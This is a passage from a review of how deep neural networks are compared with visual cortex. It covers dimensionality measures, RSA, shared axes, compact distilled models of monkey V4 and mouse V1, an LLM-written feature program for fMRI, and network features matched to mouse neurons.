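Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar change in a network. A ResNet-18 trained without labels had a power-law spectrum, but the fit became poor after further training to classify images. They suggest that specialising for a task causes the departure from a power law in both cases. Noise is another possible cause in the brain, since it can make a spectrum look flatter and fit a power law less well. Their threshold for a good fit was lenient, and they fitted the law only from about the 10th to the 100th axis, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the spectrum.

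### Networks that spread their variance widely

If the brain's response has a long tail, a network with many sizeable axes might predict it better. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, tested this with 568 layers, mostly from ResNets. They measured each layer's effective dimensionality (ED) from the variances s_k of its principal components:

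ED = (s₁ + s₂ + …)² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

A layer's effective dimensionality (ED) is 1 if one axis has all the variance and 50 if 50 axes share it equally. Layers with a higher ED better predicted recordings from macaque IT and human fMRI responses in the lateral occipital area. The relationship held when comparing the same layer across differently trained networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can explain it. It also held separately among untrained networks, networks trained with labels, and networks trained without labels. Monkey V1 was an exception, perhaps because the images in that experiment were simple textures.

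High-ED layers were also better at learning new categories. Elmoznino and Bonner represented each of 50 unfamiliar categories by the average features of 50 example images, then assigned new images to the nearest average. Many researchers had instead expected that discarding dimensions would help a network recognise objects.

These results do not measure the brain's own dimensionality. In Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations, a network with more axes can predict better even if the brain uses few, because it is more likely to contain the ones the brain uses. The relationship between effective dimensionality (ED) and prediction accuracy may also be specific to similar networks. Conwell and colleagues did not find it when they compared more varied architectures, and neither did Canatar and colleagues with monkey recordings. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that ED is comparable only between similar architectures,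 because some components, such as normalisation layers, change it for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

### Why ten axes can be enough for RSA

A handful of axes can preserve an RSA score even when thousands carry a signal. Suppose, for illustration, that variance falls as 1/rank over 10,000 axes, so that the second axis has half the variance of the first and the third has a third of it. The table gives the leading axes' share of the total variance, and their share when each variance is squared.

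| Leading axes | Share of variance | Share of squared variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 30% | 94% |
| 100 | 53% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 99.9% |

The squares matter because of how RSA compares two systems. Let z_ki be the position of photograph i on axis k, scaled so that every axis has a variance of 1, and let s_k be the axis's actual variance. One measure of the similarity between photographs i and j is

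s₁z₁ᵢz₁ⱼ + s₂z₂ᵢz₂ⱼ + … 

The full table of similarities is therefore a sum of one table per axis, each multiplied by s_k. Correlating two such tables involves multiplying their matching entries, so if both systems have the same axes with the same variances, axis k contributes in proportion to s_k². In the illustration, a table built from the first ten axes would correlate with the full table at about 0.97, although those axes hold only 30% of the variance. These weights are approximate for the many studies that use other distances or compare only the order of the entries.

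Real scans give much the same result. When Gauthaman and colleagues reduced one person's data to ten principal components, its RSA correlation with another person's data hardly changed. Chen and Bonner's ten axes are therefore enough to reproduce an RSA score, but we cannot tell from that score whether networks and brains also share the next thousand axes.

The tail matters less when the variance falls more steeply. With the exponent of −1.6 that Gauthaman and colleagues measured, the first ten of 10,000 axes would hold about 82% of the variance, rather than 30%. Exponents from different methods are not directly comparable, because each method treats noise and new images differently. The share of the visual response beyond the tenth axis is therefore still uncertain.

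A single figure for dimensionality can be just as misleading. In the 1/rank illustration, the same responses have an ED of about 58 and an effective rank of about 740, even though all 10,000 axes have some variance. Nakamura and colleagues' low estimate for V1 to V4 probably reflects a similar choice of measure, since they gave more weight to directions that recurred consistently, and weak directions rarely do.

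Axes with little variance can still be useful, and they helped Huth and colleagues identify film clips from brain activity. Telling similar scenes apart requires details that hardly affect the overall pattern of similarity. Gauthaman and colleagues expect the low-variance axes to carry these details, such as fine texture in early visual areas and materials or exact shape in later areas, but they have not tested this.

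The answer also affects whether networks are worth comparing. In 2025, a conference debate organised by Fedorenko, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations*, considered the hypothesis that people share whatever networks have in common and nothing that is specific to one network. The organisers note that comparing models is futile if this is true. The evidence so far does not support the hypothesis in this strong form. Chen and Bonner found many axes with intermediate scores on both measures, and networks with the same universal axes still differed in their match to the brain.

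### Single axes or the space they span

Two systems can share a space but have different axes. Ridge regression gives the same predictions after any rotation of the features, so a high universality score means that other networks contain the information on an axis, though they may not have a matching axis of their own. Gauthaman and colleagues also rotated people's responses before comparing them, so their comparison doesn't test whether people share the same axes.

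Khosla and Williams contrast two hypotheses about networks trained from different random weights. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, the networks learn the same space but divide it among their units in unrelated ways. Under the convergent basis hypothesis, individual units in different networks come to respond to the same things. To test these, they gradually rotated one network's features and tracked a similarity score that matches units with units. Rotation changed the score, including in deep layers, which it would not have done if the axes were arbitrary.

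In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to several kinds of brain data. Their conference abstract reports that axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and tasks, and between brains and networks. Measuring axis alignment also separated models that scored about equally on standard measures. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports some agreement between axes but not a one-to-one match.

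One explanation for such agreement is that some axes work better than others, because units set negative values to zero along their own axes. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small networks to classify images while pushing the axes of one layer towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. But the alignment score also depends on what information the layer contains, so pushing a network away from the reference may have removed useful information as well as rotating the axes.

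Other evidence suggests that the agreement is limited. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports that separately trained networks look alike on some tests, apart from the order of their units, but not when individual units are compared. Single neurons may not be the best axes for the brain either. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) reports that models of V1 predict patterns shared across many neurons over 25% better than they predict single neurons.

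Comparing axes can also reveal differences between brain areas. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) decomposes brain responses into components that are each active for only some images. The ventral stream had components for faces, places, bodies, text and food. The lateral stream, which runs along the side of the brain, had components for social interactions, implied motion and hand actions. When compared using these components, standard vision networks matched the ventral stream better than the lateral stream or the dorsal stream, which runs towards the top of the brain.

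A further test limits how many units a model may use. In *Modeling visual cortex by maximizing layer-wise multiscale manifold capacity*, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) applied it to recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. For each neuron, they used lasso regression, which replaces the squared penalty in ridge regression with λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_p|) and so sets many weights to exactly zero. They adjusted λ until k units remained, then refitted those units with ridge regression. They repeated this for ten values of k between 5 and 1,000.

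Unlike a ridge score from all units, the accuracy of a prediction from five units depends on the axes. A rotation that mixes thousands of units could spread a useful feature over all of them. The ridge score would stay the same, but any five units would then predict poorly.

Trained and random networks generally differed most when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the random network came close to a trained classifier only when the regression could combine hundreds of units. In V2, the networks differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict, and adding more units improved predictions at about the same rate for all of them. Training therefore concentrates useful information in individual units, in addition to adding information that a large regression can find.

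Yerxa and colleagues applied the same test to a new network in which each layer learns separately, without labels. With the usual regression, it predicted all three areas better than an ordinary classifier of the same design and about as well as one trained to resist small changes to the image. Its advantage remained when the regression could use only a few units, so the advantage does not depend on combining thousands of them.

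Predictions keep improving as the model uses more units, so the test does not show how many are enough. It also uses only 450 images for V1 and V2 and 480 for V4, which makes it hard to choose reliably between thousands of correlated units. The closest fMRI result is Mao and colleagues' match between voxels and single dictionary items, but a voxel could require many units even if each of its neurons matched just one.

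## Replacing the large network with a small or hand-written model

Even when five units are enough to predict a neuron's responses, each unit in a deep layer depends on all the layers before it, which may contain millions of parameters. Some researchers have therefore replaced the network, either with one small enough to inspect filter by filter or with features written in code.

The simplest way to get a smaller model is to remove parts of an existing one. Abbasi-Asl and Yu proposed this in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4* (2020) because models with hundreds of filters did not provide a short list of what a neuron responds to. Kamali, Suratgar and colleagues applied it to fMRI data from six people who watched films in *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* (2025). They removed filters from AlexNet until predictions became slightly worse.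 On held-out film, the reduced models predicted about as well as the full one and gave more stable descriptions of what the voxels respond to. But the remaining features still came from an image classifier, and the researchers combined them into principal components before fitting the weights.

### A large model of monkey V4

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, first built a large model of neurons in macaque V4, with 60 million parameters, rather than relying on a ready-made classifier alone. They then made a separate small model of each neuron, with about 5,000 times fewer parameters. Their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, gives the figures for each step.

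The data came from electrode arrays in three monkeys. In a typical session, the arrays recorded about 50 neurons while the monkey saw about 2,000 images, each for a tenth of a second. The 44 sessions used about 78,000 different images in total.

The large model passes an image through part of ResNet-50, feeds the resulting features into 25 small networks and averages their predictions. The small networks have the same design but start from different random weights. If they disagree about a photograph, the existing data do not determine how the neurons will respond to it, so a recording would be especially informative. In some sessions, Cowley and colleagues therefore retrained the model on all the earlier recordings, ranked 500,000 photographs by disagreement and showed the monkey the highest-ranked ones. This is a closed-loop experiment, because the results of one session determine the images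 in the next.

They also showed what they call gaudy images. They made these from photographs by setting each pixel's red, green and blue values to the maximum if they were above the average for that colour, and to zero if they were below it. The resulting images have harsh edges and very strong colours. A model trained on gaudy and closed-loop images predicted responses to ordinary photographs better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

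On held-out sessions, the large model explained 60% of the explainable variance in the median neuron. A linear readout from ResNet-50, the best of the classifiers tested, explained 45%.

### Distillation and pruning

Cowley and colleagues trained a small network directly on the recordings, using five layers with 100 filters each. It fitted the noise in the training data and explained only 11% of the explainable variance on new images.

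Distillation avoids this problem by training the small network to copy the large one. The researchers used the large model to predict each neuron's response to 12 million photographs, then trained the small network on these predictions. The predictions contain no recording noise, and the large model can produce one for every available photograph. But they add no new information about the neuron, so the small network also learns the large model's mistakes.

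The researchers then pruned the distilled network to remove the filters that mattered least. They ran 5,000 photographs through it and ranked each layer's filters by how much their output varied from one photograph to another. Working from the last layer back to the first, they removed as many of the least variable filters as they could while preserving at least 90% of the variance in each layer's output. They then retrained the remaining network.

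This produced 219 compact models, one for each held-out neuron. The median compact model has 164 filters, few enough to show in a single diagram, and explains 55% of the explainable variance. That is five percentage points less than the large model but still more than ResNet-50. In the 2026 paper, Cowley and colleagues report that they could also strongly compress models of V1 and IT.

### Testing the compact models on neurons

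Because the compact models learned from another model, Cowley and colleagues checked them with new recordings in two monkeys. For each model, they searched 500,000 photographs for those with the highest predicted response and synthesised images to raise the prediction further. The chosen photographs evoked responses 2.4 times as strong as random photographs did, and the synthesised images 2.5 times as strong. The models had predicted a larger advantage for the synthesised images, so they overestimated responses to images that look unlike photographs.

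In a more demanding test, the researchers altered photographs only slightly, changing pixel values by about 4% of their range on average. Alterations meant to raise a neuron's response increased it by 84% on average, and those meant to lower it reduced it by 33%. A model that had only learned what kind of object a neuron prefers could hardly have found these alterations, because the altered photographs still look much like the originals.

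The arrays can shift between sessions, so the researchers could not be sure they were recording the same neurons each time. They paired each recorded neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the other images. The tests therefore show that the models describe real V4 neurons, though not necessarily the ones that supplied the training data.

### Shared filters and a dot detector

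Most compact models have many filters in the first three layers and far fewer in the last two. Cowley and colleagues call the drop between the third and fourth layers the consolidation step. Models of different neurons process images in similar ways until this step and differ after it.

To find out how much the neurons can share, the researchers built a single model in which all the neurons use the same filters in the first three layers. With only ten filters per layer, it predicted responses better than ResNet-50 did, and the improvement levelled off at around 50 filters per layer. Random shared filters did worse, so the choice of filters matters. The results suggest that V4 neurons can have very different preferences because they combine a common set of simple features in different ways.

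One compact model shows what such a combination might look like. It responds most to three or four small dots, and Cowley and colleagues confirmed that some real V4 neurons also respond most to dots. They switched off the model's filters one at a time to see how it distinguishes small dots from large ones. Without one filter in the fourth layer, the model responded much the same to dots of all sizes. No single filter in the third layer was as important, and the model still distinguished dot sizes with 40 of that layer's 54 filters switched off.

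Six of the most important third-layer filters explain the preference. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner, and increase the model's response. The other two respond to large edges and reduce it.

- A small dot activates all four corner filters at nearly the same place, so their outputs add up to a large value. It has no large edges, so there is little inhibition.
- With a large dot, the corners are too far apart for the outputs to overlap, and the edges cause strong inhibition.
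- A tiny dot produces too little activity in any of the filters.

None of these filters detects a dot by itself. The model's preference depends on how far apart the corners are and on the balance between excitation and inhibition.

This suggests that dot-selective V4 neurons receive excitation from neurons that respond to curved corners and closely balanced inhibition from neurons that respond to large edges. The same V1 and V2 neurons should also contribute, directly or indirectly, to V4 neurons with other preferences. Cowley and colleagues propose testing this hypothesis by tracing connections and disrupting parts of the circuit. For example, silencing the inputs that respond to large edges should make a dot-selective neuron respond more to large dots.

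### Two layers for V1

Models of V1 can be even smaller. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) started with a four-layer network and removed parts as long as it predicted neural responses equally well. They recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice with a microscope that detects light from active neurons, and analysed the 14,504 that responded reliably. Each mouse saw more than 30,000 images. They also used existing electrode recordings of 166 neurons in two monkeys.

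In mice, a one-layer network explained 61% of the explainable variance, a two-layer network 71%, and three- and four-layer networks 73%. In monkeys, networks with two and four layers both explained 56%. The best earlier model of the monkey data, which used features from the fifth layer of a large image classifier, explained 50%. So two filtering steps may be enough to predict a V1 neuron's response to a photograph, although studies had often used many more.

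The first layer needs only 16 filters, most of which look like Gabor filters or like spots with a contrasting surround. A model of all the neurons together needed about 320 filters in the second layer, and its predictions became clearly worse with fewer. But when Du and colleagues fitted a separate model to each neuron, a mouse neuron needed only about 32 second-layer filters on average and a monkey neuron 7. These "minimodels" predicted as well as the model with 320. Each neuron uses a small selection of second-layer features, which varies from neuron to neuron.

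The minimodels also helped explain why some V1 neurons in mice respond similarly to different pieces of the same texture, such as two patches cut from one large photograph. Most of this tolerance appeared in the models' last step, which adds up each feature over part of the image, whereas a common view is that it builds up gradually over many stages. The tolerance was greater in models that added up features over a wider area or used more varied features.

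### Features written by a language model

A compact network has few filters, but someone still has to work out what they do. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, avoided this step by having an AI agent write the features as a program. The agent, a language model that could write and run code, was not allowed to train anything, so every filter and number in the program had to come from a formula, a written constant or a fixed random seed.

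The agent wrote a program that turns a photograph into fewer than 10,000 features. A fixed procedure then fitted these features to brain responses with ridge regression and returned the correlation on other photographs. The agent had access only to these scores, not the brain data, and used them to revise the program. The search ran for 600 rounds on fMRI responses from five people, who saw 25,052 natural images between them.

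Most of the improvement came in the first nine rounds, when the agent wrote Gabor filters and divisive normalisation, which scales down a filter's output according to the activity around it. Both are textbook models of V1. The average correlation rose to 0.467 by round 87 and to 0.488 by round 600, while the program grew from 373 lines to 865.

The final program first separates brightness from red-green and blue-yellow colour contrasts. It applies Gabor and spot-like filters at three scales and normalises the results. Other steps detect texture boundaries, measure how sharply contours bend, distinguish lines from edges and record which features tend to occur together. Another step uses changes in brightness to classify image patches as pits, valleys, saddles, ridges or bumps. The program then summarises all the resulting maps over a grid that is finer near the centre of gaze. This produces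 9,996 features, which Mehta and colleagues group into 14 named computations.

To test the program on new people and photographs, they left its features unchanged and fitted only the regression weights to responses from four people in NSD. They compared it with seven earlier hand-designed models, including Gabor filters and HMAX. In the early visual areas, the program's predictions had an average correlation of 0.443 with the responses, compared with 0.400 for the best of the seven. The program also matched a pretrained AlexNet in accuracy there. In the ventral areas, the program scored 0.317, the best earlier model 0.256 and AlexNet 0.391. The seven earlier models combined scored only 0.283, so the program's advantage over them did not come simply from pooling existing features.

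Based on the squares of these correlations, the program explains roughly two-thirds as much variance in the ventral areas as AlexNet does. Mehta and colleagues suggest that it explains less because it has only one or two stages of processing, and that writing a deep hierarchy by hand is still an open problem. St-Yves and colleagues' network, which was trained on NSD responses, predicted V1 to V4 better than AlexNet did, so AlexNet is also a modest standard for the early areas.

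A further test examined whether a short description could capture the program. A language model summarised the code in 185 words, and four new sessions rebuilt the program from the summary alone. The rebuilt programs scored 0.451 on average, compared with 0.488 for the original. But normalised Gabor filters alone score 0.430, so the rebuilt programs recovered only 37% of the original's improvement over this much simpler model. Much of that improvement therefore depends on details that a short summary leaves out. The original code contains about 1,000 numerical constants, three times as many as the rebuilt versions.

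### What the named computations contribute

Because the prediction is a weighted sum, Mehta and colleagues could split it into one part per computation. If ŷ is the prediction for a voxel, ŷ_c is the part that comes from computation c, and y is the measured response, then

correlation of ŷ and y = Σ_c cov(ŷ_c, y) / (σ_ŷ σ_y)

Here cov is the covariance, and σ_ŷ and σ_y are the standard deviations of the prediction and the response. Dividing each term by the total gives the computation's share of the correlation.

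These shares differ between areas in the five people whose data guided the search. Surface geometry, which classifies patches as pits, ridges and so on, accounts for 38% of the correlation in V1 but 15% in the parahippocampal place area (PPA). The share from Gabor energy falls from about 10% in V1 to V3 to under 3% in the PPA and the fusiform face area (FFA). The share from contour curvature rises from 5% or less in V1 to V4 to 15% in the FFA. The share from channel correlations, which measure how strongly pairs of features occur together, rises from about 3% to about 10% in both the FFA and the PPA.

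The 14 computations overlap heavily, and ridge regression divides the weight among correlated features in ways that need not match the brain, so the fitted weights don't establish that V1 mainly computes surface geometry. The researchers therefore removed one computation at a time and refitted the regression. The table gives the resulting loss as a percentage of the full model's squared correlation. A negative number means that predictions improved. For Gabor energy and surface geometry, the table covers the features that record a local average.

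| Computation removed, Mehta and colleagues | V1 | V4 | FFA | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor energy | 2.0% | 0.2% | −1.0% | −0.4% |
| Surface geometry | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Contour curvature | 0.0% | −0.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Channel correlations | −0.1% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Not unique to any of the 14 | 96.0% | 95.2% | 88.2% | 93.5% |

Surface geometry has a share of 38% in V1, but removing it makes predictions only 1.5% worse, because the other features can make nearly the same predictions. This overlap is expected, since the program finds pits and ridges from second derivatives of smoothed brightness, and a filter that computes a second derivative has light and dark bands much like those of a Gabor filter. Surface geometry could therefore have a large share in V1 even if V1's responses have nothing to do with the shape of surfaces.

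The losses are also an imperfect guide, because if two computations can replace each other, removing either one reduces prediction accuracy only slightly, even if the model needs at least one of them. Between 88% and 96% of the squared correlation cannot be credited to any single computation. The clearest result is for channel correlations in the FFA, which have both a sizeable share and the largest unique contribution.

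Even for the fusiform face area (FFA), the name reveals little about what the area represents. The program predicts the strongest FFA responses to photographs of faces and people, but an image synthesised to raise the predicted response further shows a central skin-coloured blob. Mehta and colleagues note that such images show which image statistics the model associates with an area, but not that the area represents faces as a category.

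### What a small model can show

A small model that predicts visual cortex responses well shows that a simple computation is sufficient for those predictions, so a very large network isn't necessary. It does not show that the brain performs the same computation, because other computations might predict the responses equally well.

The studies themselves give reasons for caution. When Cowley and colleagues pruned from the first layer to the last instead of from last to first, the models kept about 100 more filters. The number of filters in a compact model thus depends partly on the procedure, although the researchers report that the drop at the consolidation step does not. The compact models also leave 45% of the explainable variance in the median neuron unexplained, so they are only partly sufficient to account for neural responses. They also lack the feedback and recurrent connections found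 in the visual cortex.

A small model is more useful as a source of experiments. In Pecchia's *Small models, big insights into vision*, Matt Smith, one of Cowley's co-authors, says that such models help researchers form hypotheses to test in the lab. The dot detector predicts a neuron's inputs more directly than any set of weights on ResNet-50 features would have. In The Public's Radio's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, Mitya Chklovskii, a neuroscientist outside the team, says that the model could help explain the human brain if it really replicates strategies found in nature. Experiments on the circuit would have to establish whether it does.

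A whole area can also require many features or parameters even when the model of each neuron is small. Du and colleagues needed about 7 second-layer features to model one monkey V1 neuron but 320 to model the population. In V4, a compact model of one neuron has about 12,000 parameters, so the full set of 219 models has about 2.6 million. Sharing the early layers would reduce this number, but each neuron would still need its own consolidation step.

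An even simpler model of mouse V1 makes the same point. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes how a language model searched for an equation for the way a neuron's response changes with the orientation of a pattern. It tried a few hundred candidates in 45 minutes, at a cost of $8.25. The researchers' conference abstract, *AI-DISCOVERED TUNING EQUATIONS EXPLAIN HIGH-DIMENSIONAL POPULATION CODES*, gives the basic form as

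response ∝ exp(−|θ|^p)

where θ is the scaled difference from the neuron's preferred orientation. The usual bell curve has p = 2, but the recorded neurons clustered around p = 1, which gives the curve a sharp peak. This fits single neurons only slightly better. At the level of the population, though, the difference is large, because building a sharp peak out of smooth waves takes many more of them than building a rounded one. Thousands of neurons that each follow this short equation can therefore produce responses that vary along many axes.

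In human fMRI, the neurons in a voxel may each depend on a different handful of features, which may limit how far researchers can compress a model of that voxel.

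## Network findings looked for in brains, and brain data used to read networks

A network trained only to name objects might still show researchers what to look for in the brain if networks and brains develop some of the same features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the universality hypothesis for artificial networks, an openly speculative claim that similar features, with similar connections between them, form across models and tasks. Extended to brains, the hypothesis is that different systems that learn from natural images arrive at the same features.

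This claim is about individual features, so it is more specific than the statistical evidence that networks and brains share axes. A feature need not be a single unit. Olah and colleagues define it as a direction in a layer's activity, because some units respond to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

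### Fine texture on one side, coarse pattern on the other

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes an unexpected feature of InceptionV1. In one early layer, 15 units respond when one side of their patch of the image contains fine texture and the other side contains a coarse or blurred pattern. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, meaning light and dark alternate over short distances, and a coarse pattern has a low one.

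To check this, Schubert and colleagues synthesised images to activate the units. These images always contrasted fine detail with coarse, even when the search favoured images that differed from one another. Among the photographs that activated one unit most was one of a hummingbird's small head feathers against a blurred background. The researchers also drew artificial patterns, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle.

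The weights show how the network computes the feature. The units in the layer before fall into two main groups, one that responds to fine texture and one that responds to coarse patterns, both largely regardless of orientation. If F and C are the activity of these groups on each side of the patch, a unit that prefers fine texture on the left computes roughly

response ≈ F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left

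with negative totals set to zero. When the same texture covers both sides, the terms cancel and the unit stays silent. The other units use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements.

The next layer uses these units mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, each time 29% to 33% of the way through the network. This supports universality among networks that classify photographs, but the networks might all have learned the feature from the blurred backgrounds that cameras produce.

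### A two-part receptive field in mouse V1

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found neurons with a similar preference in mouse V1. They studied how much an image can change without losing its effect on a neuron. The classic example of this tolerance is the complex cell, which responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall, while a simple cell also needs the bands to be in a particular place. Earlier experiments mostly used stripes or familiar objects, so they could find only the kinds of tolerance that researchers had thought to test.

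The experiment was a closed loop that took two days:

1. On the first day, awake mice saw 5,100 photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons.
2. Overnight, the researchers trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's responses, with corrections for eye movements, running and pupil size. They then used these networks to synthesise images for individual neurons.
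3. On the second day, they showed the images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons.

Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses to new photographs was 0.71 after correction for noise.

For each neuron, Ding and colleagues first synthesised the image x* with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each satisfied

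r̂(xᵢ) ≥ 0.85 r̂(x*)

where r̂ is the predicted response. They chose 85% because even a complex cell responds slightly less to some positions of the stripes than to others. As a check, they ran the method on simulated cells. It returned nearly identical images for simple cells, and stripes in varying positions for complex cells, as it should.

For many of the real neurons, the 20 images had two parts. One part looked much the same in every image, while the other contained different pieces of a single texture. To test this description, the researchers made new images by keeping part of x* fixed and filling the rest with random pieces of a synthesised texture. For comparison, they also made images entirely of texture. The table shows how the neurons in the mice responded.

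| Images in Ding and colleagues | Measured response |
|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% of the response to x* |
| Fixed part plus texture | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Texture only | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| x* altered at random | 55% of the response to the varied images |
| Natural image patches similar to x* | 63% of the response to the varied images |

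The images in the last two rows drove the neurons less than the varied images did, even though they were closer to x* pixel by pixel. The neurons therefore tolerate particular changes, not just any small change. Both parts of x* also contribute to the response, which fell to 74% without the fixed part and to 33% without the textured part.

A classifier using the activity of the V1 population could distinguish two of a neuron's images 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the varied images did not look alike to the mice, despite their poor eyesight. Electrode recordings and microscope imaging gave similar results, so an imaging artefact is unlikely.

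The first closed-loop tests used neurons whose images were especially varied. A further test gave similar results with neurons chosen at random from the roughly 79% that were reliable and well predicted. Across neurons, the variation among each neuron's 20 images ranged continuously from the level of simulated simple cells to that of simulated complex cells. When the researchers built images from two fully overlapping parts, the images varied less and had lower predicted responses, so the two-part structure is not just a blend of the simple and complex types.

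### How close the match is

The resemblance to the network's units depends on spatial frequency. For about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the textured part of the synthesised images had finer detail than the fixed part. When the mice saw images of this kind, their neurons responded strongly.

Two further tests used only the fitted model. In the first, the researchers searched more than a million patches from bird photographs. The patches with the highest predicted responses tended to have the bird's outline where the two parts of the receptive field meet. In the second, they replaced the bird and its background with stripes. The model predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most to a picture containing a boundary. The best boundary separated stripes that differed only in spatial frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%.

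These predictions suggest that frequency contrast affects many of the neurons but is not always their strongest driver. Its predicted effect in natural patches was also small, with a median correlation between detail and predicted response of 0.09 in the textured part and −0.14 in the fixed part.

Another difference is that Schubert and colleagues defined the network's units by the contrast between fine and coarse patterns, while Ding and colleagues defined the two parts of the mouse neurons' receptive field by how much each can change. Researchers could compare units and neurons directly by showing the mice the patterns that Schubert and colleagues drew for InceptionV1 and plotting the same response curves for both.

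The match does not yet extend to the connections between neurons either. Ding and colleagues examined connections in V1 of another mouse, using recorded responses and electron microscope images of the same tissue. They scored each neuron's tolerance on a scale from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. Neurons scored 0.16 higher on average than the neurons that sent them signals, compared with a difference of 0.14 for nearby pairs without a connection. This fits the idea that tolerance increases from one neuron to the next, but the effect is small and comes from only 19 sending neurons. The result does not show that the two-part neurons combine separate inputs for fine and coarse patterns, as the network's units do.

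### A match made afterwards

The network finding does not seem to have guided the search in mice. The method looks for any set of varied images that drive a neuron and does not favour a contrast in frequency. An early conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022), named the effect after its tolerance to a pattern's position, not after a difference in frequency. The 2026 paper mentions the network's units only in its discussion.

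In their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues adapted their image synthesis from a technique for visualising what network units respond to. They also suggest in the preprint's abstract that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They omit this claim from the published abstract and say only, in the published discussion, that the feature may be common to both.

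The search was unguided, so the researchers were less likely to find the feature merely because they expected it. But a match made afterwards is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because networks contain hundreds of kinds of unit, and a newly discovered type of neuron has many chances to resemble one of them. To judge how surprising the match is, we would need to know how many other network features researchers have looked for in V1 without success.

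Curve detectors are weaker evidence still that networks can predict what is in the brain, because researchers had already found neurons in animals that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, examines ten units in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. Simple line drawings of curves could raise a unit's activity as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Experiments on curve-selective neurons in animals had inspired these tests, so both the feature and the way to test for it came from neuroscience.

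Curve detectors support universality in the other direction, from brains to networks. Olah and colleagues report finding them in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, though none was trained to detect curves. This suggests that a network can arrive at a feature that animals also have. But the researchers knew what to look for, and curves are an obvious thing for a visual system to detect.

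Bao and colleagues' discovery of areas in monkey IT that prefer stubby inanimate objects is still the best example of a prediction from a network, but the prediction concerned a broad region of object space, not an individual feature. Cowley and colleagues' dot detector predicts which inputs a V4 neuron receives, but this prediction has not yet been tested with the circuit experiments they propose.

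### From mouse V1 to human cortex

The mouse result makes it less likely that the contrast between fine and coarse patterns matters only in networks trained on photographs. Many mouse V1 neurons respond to a similar contrast, although mice do not learn to see from photographs with blurred backgrounds. This is a good reason to look for the feature in people, but it is not evidence that people have it.

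One obstacle is that V1 differs between species. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues (2024) tested different parts of the receptive field with small patches of moving stripes and found that orientation preferences vary across a mouse neuron's receptive field, whereas receptive fields in primate V1 are closer to Gabor filters. The two-part structure could be part of this difference. Ding and colleagues list a comparison with primates as future work.

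If the human visual cortex has such neurons, they may not be in V1. The units appear about a third of the way through the networks, but a layer's depth does not reliably indicate which visual area the layer corresponds to, so researchers would probably have to search several areas.

Human fMRI could easily miss these neurons because it averages over many neurons in each voxel. If half the neurons in a voxel respond at 10 when fine texture is on the left and 2 when it is on the right, and the other half do the opposite, the average is 6 in both cases. The voxel might still respond more to a boundary between fine and coarse patterns than to a uniform texture, but so might a voxel where some neurons respond to fine texture and others to coarse patterns, with no single neuron comparing the two. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys, or in patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons,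 would be a better test.

Some indirect support comes from behavioural experiments, cited by Ding and colleagues, in which people tended to see the region with finer detail as the object and the rest as background. Andreas Tolias, a senior researcher on the mouse study, says in the University of Göttingen's announcement that the neurons carry the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background. But people could use this difference in detail without having neurons like those in mice, and the mouse experiments did not test whether the animals use the signal to find objects.

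### Reading networks with human brain data

Researchers can also use the brain to interpret a network. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, Gee and Shi, 2024) fitted encoding models to brain data from three people in NSD, treated the functions of the visual areas as known, and examined how each network organises its features. It compared vision transformers that had the same basic architecture but different training.

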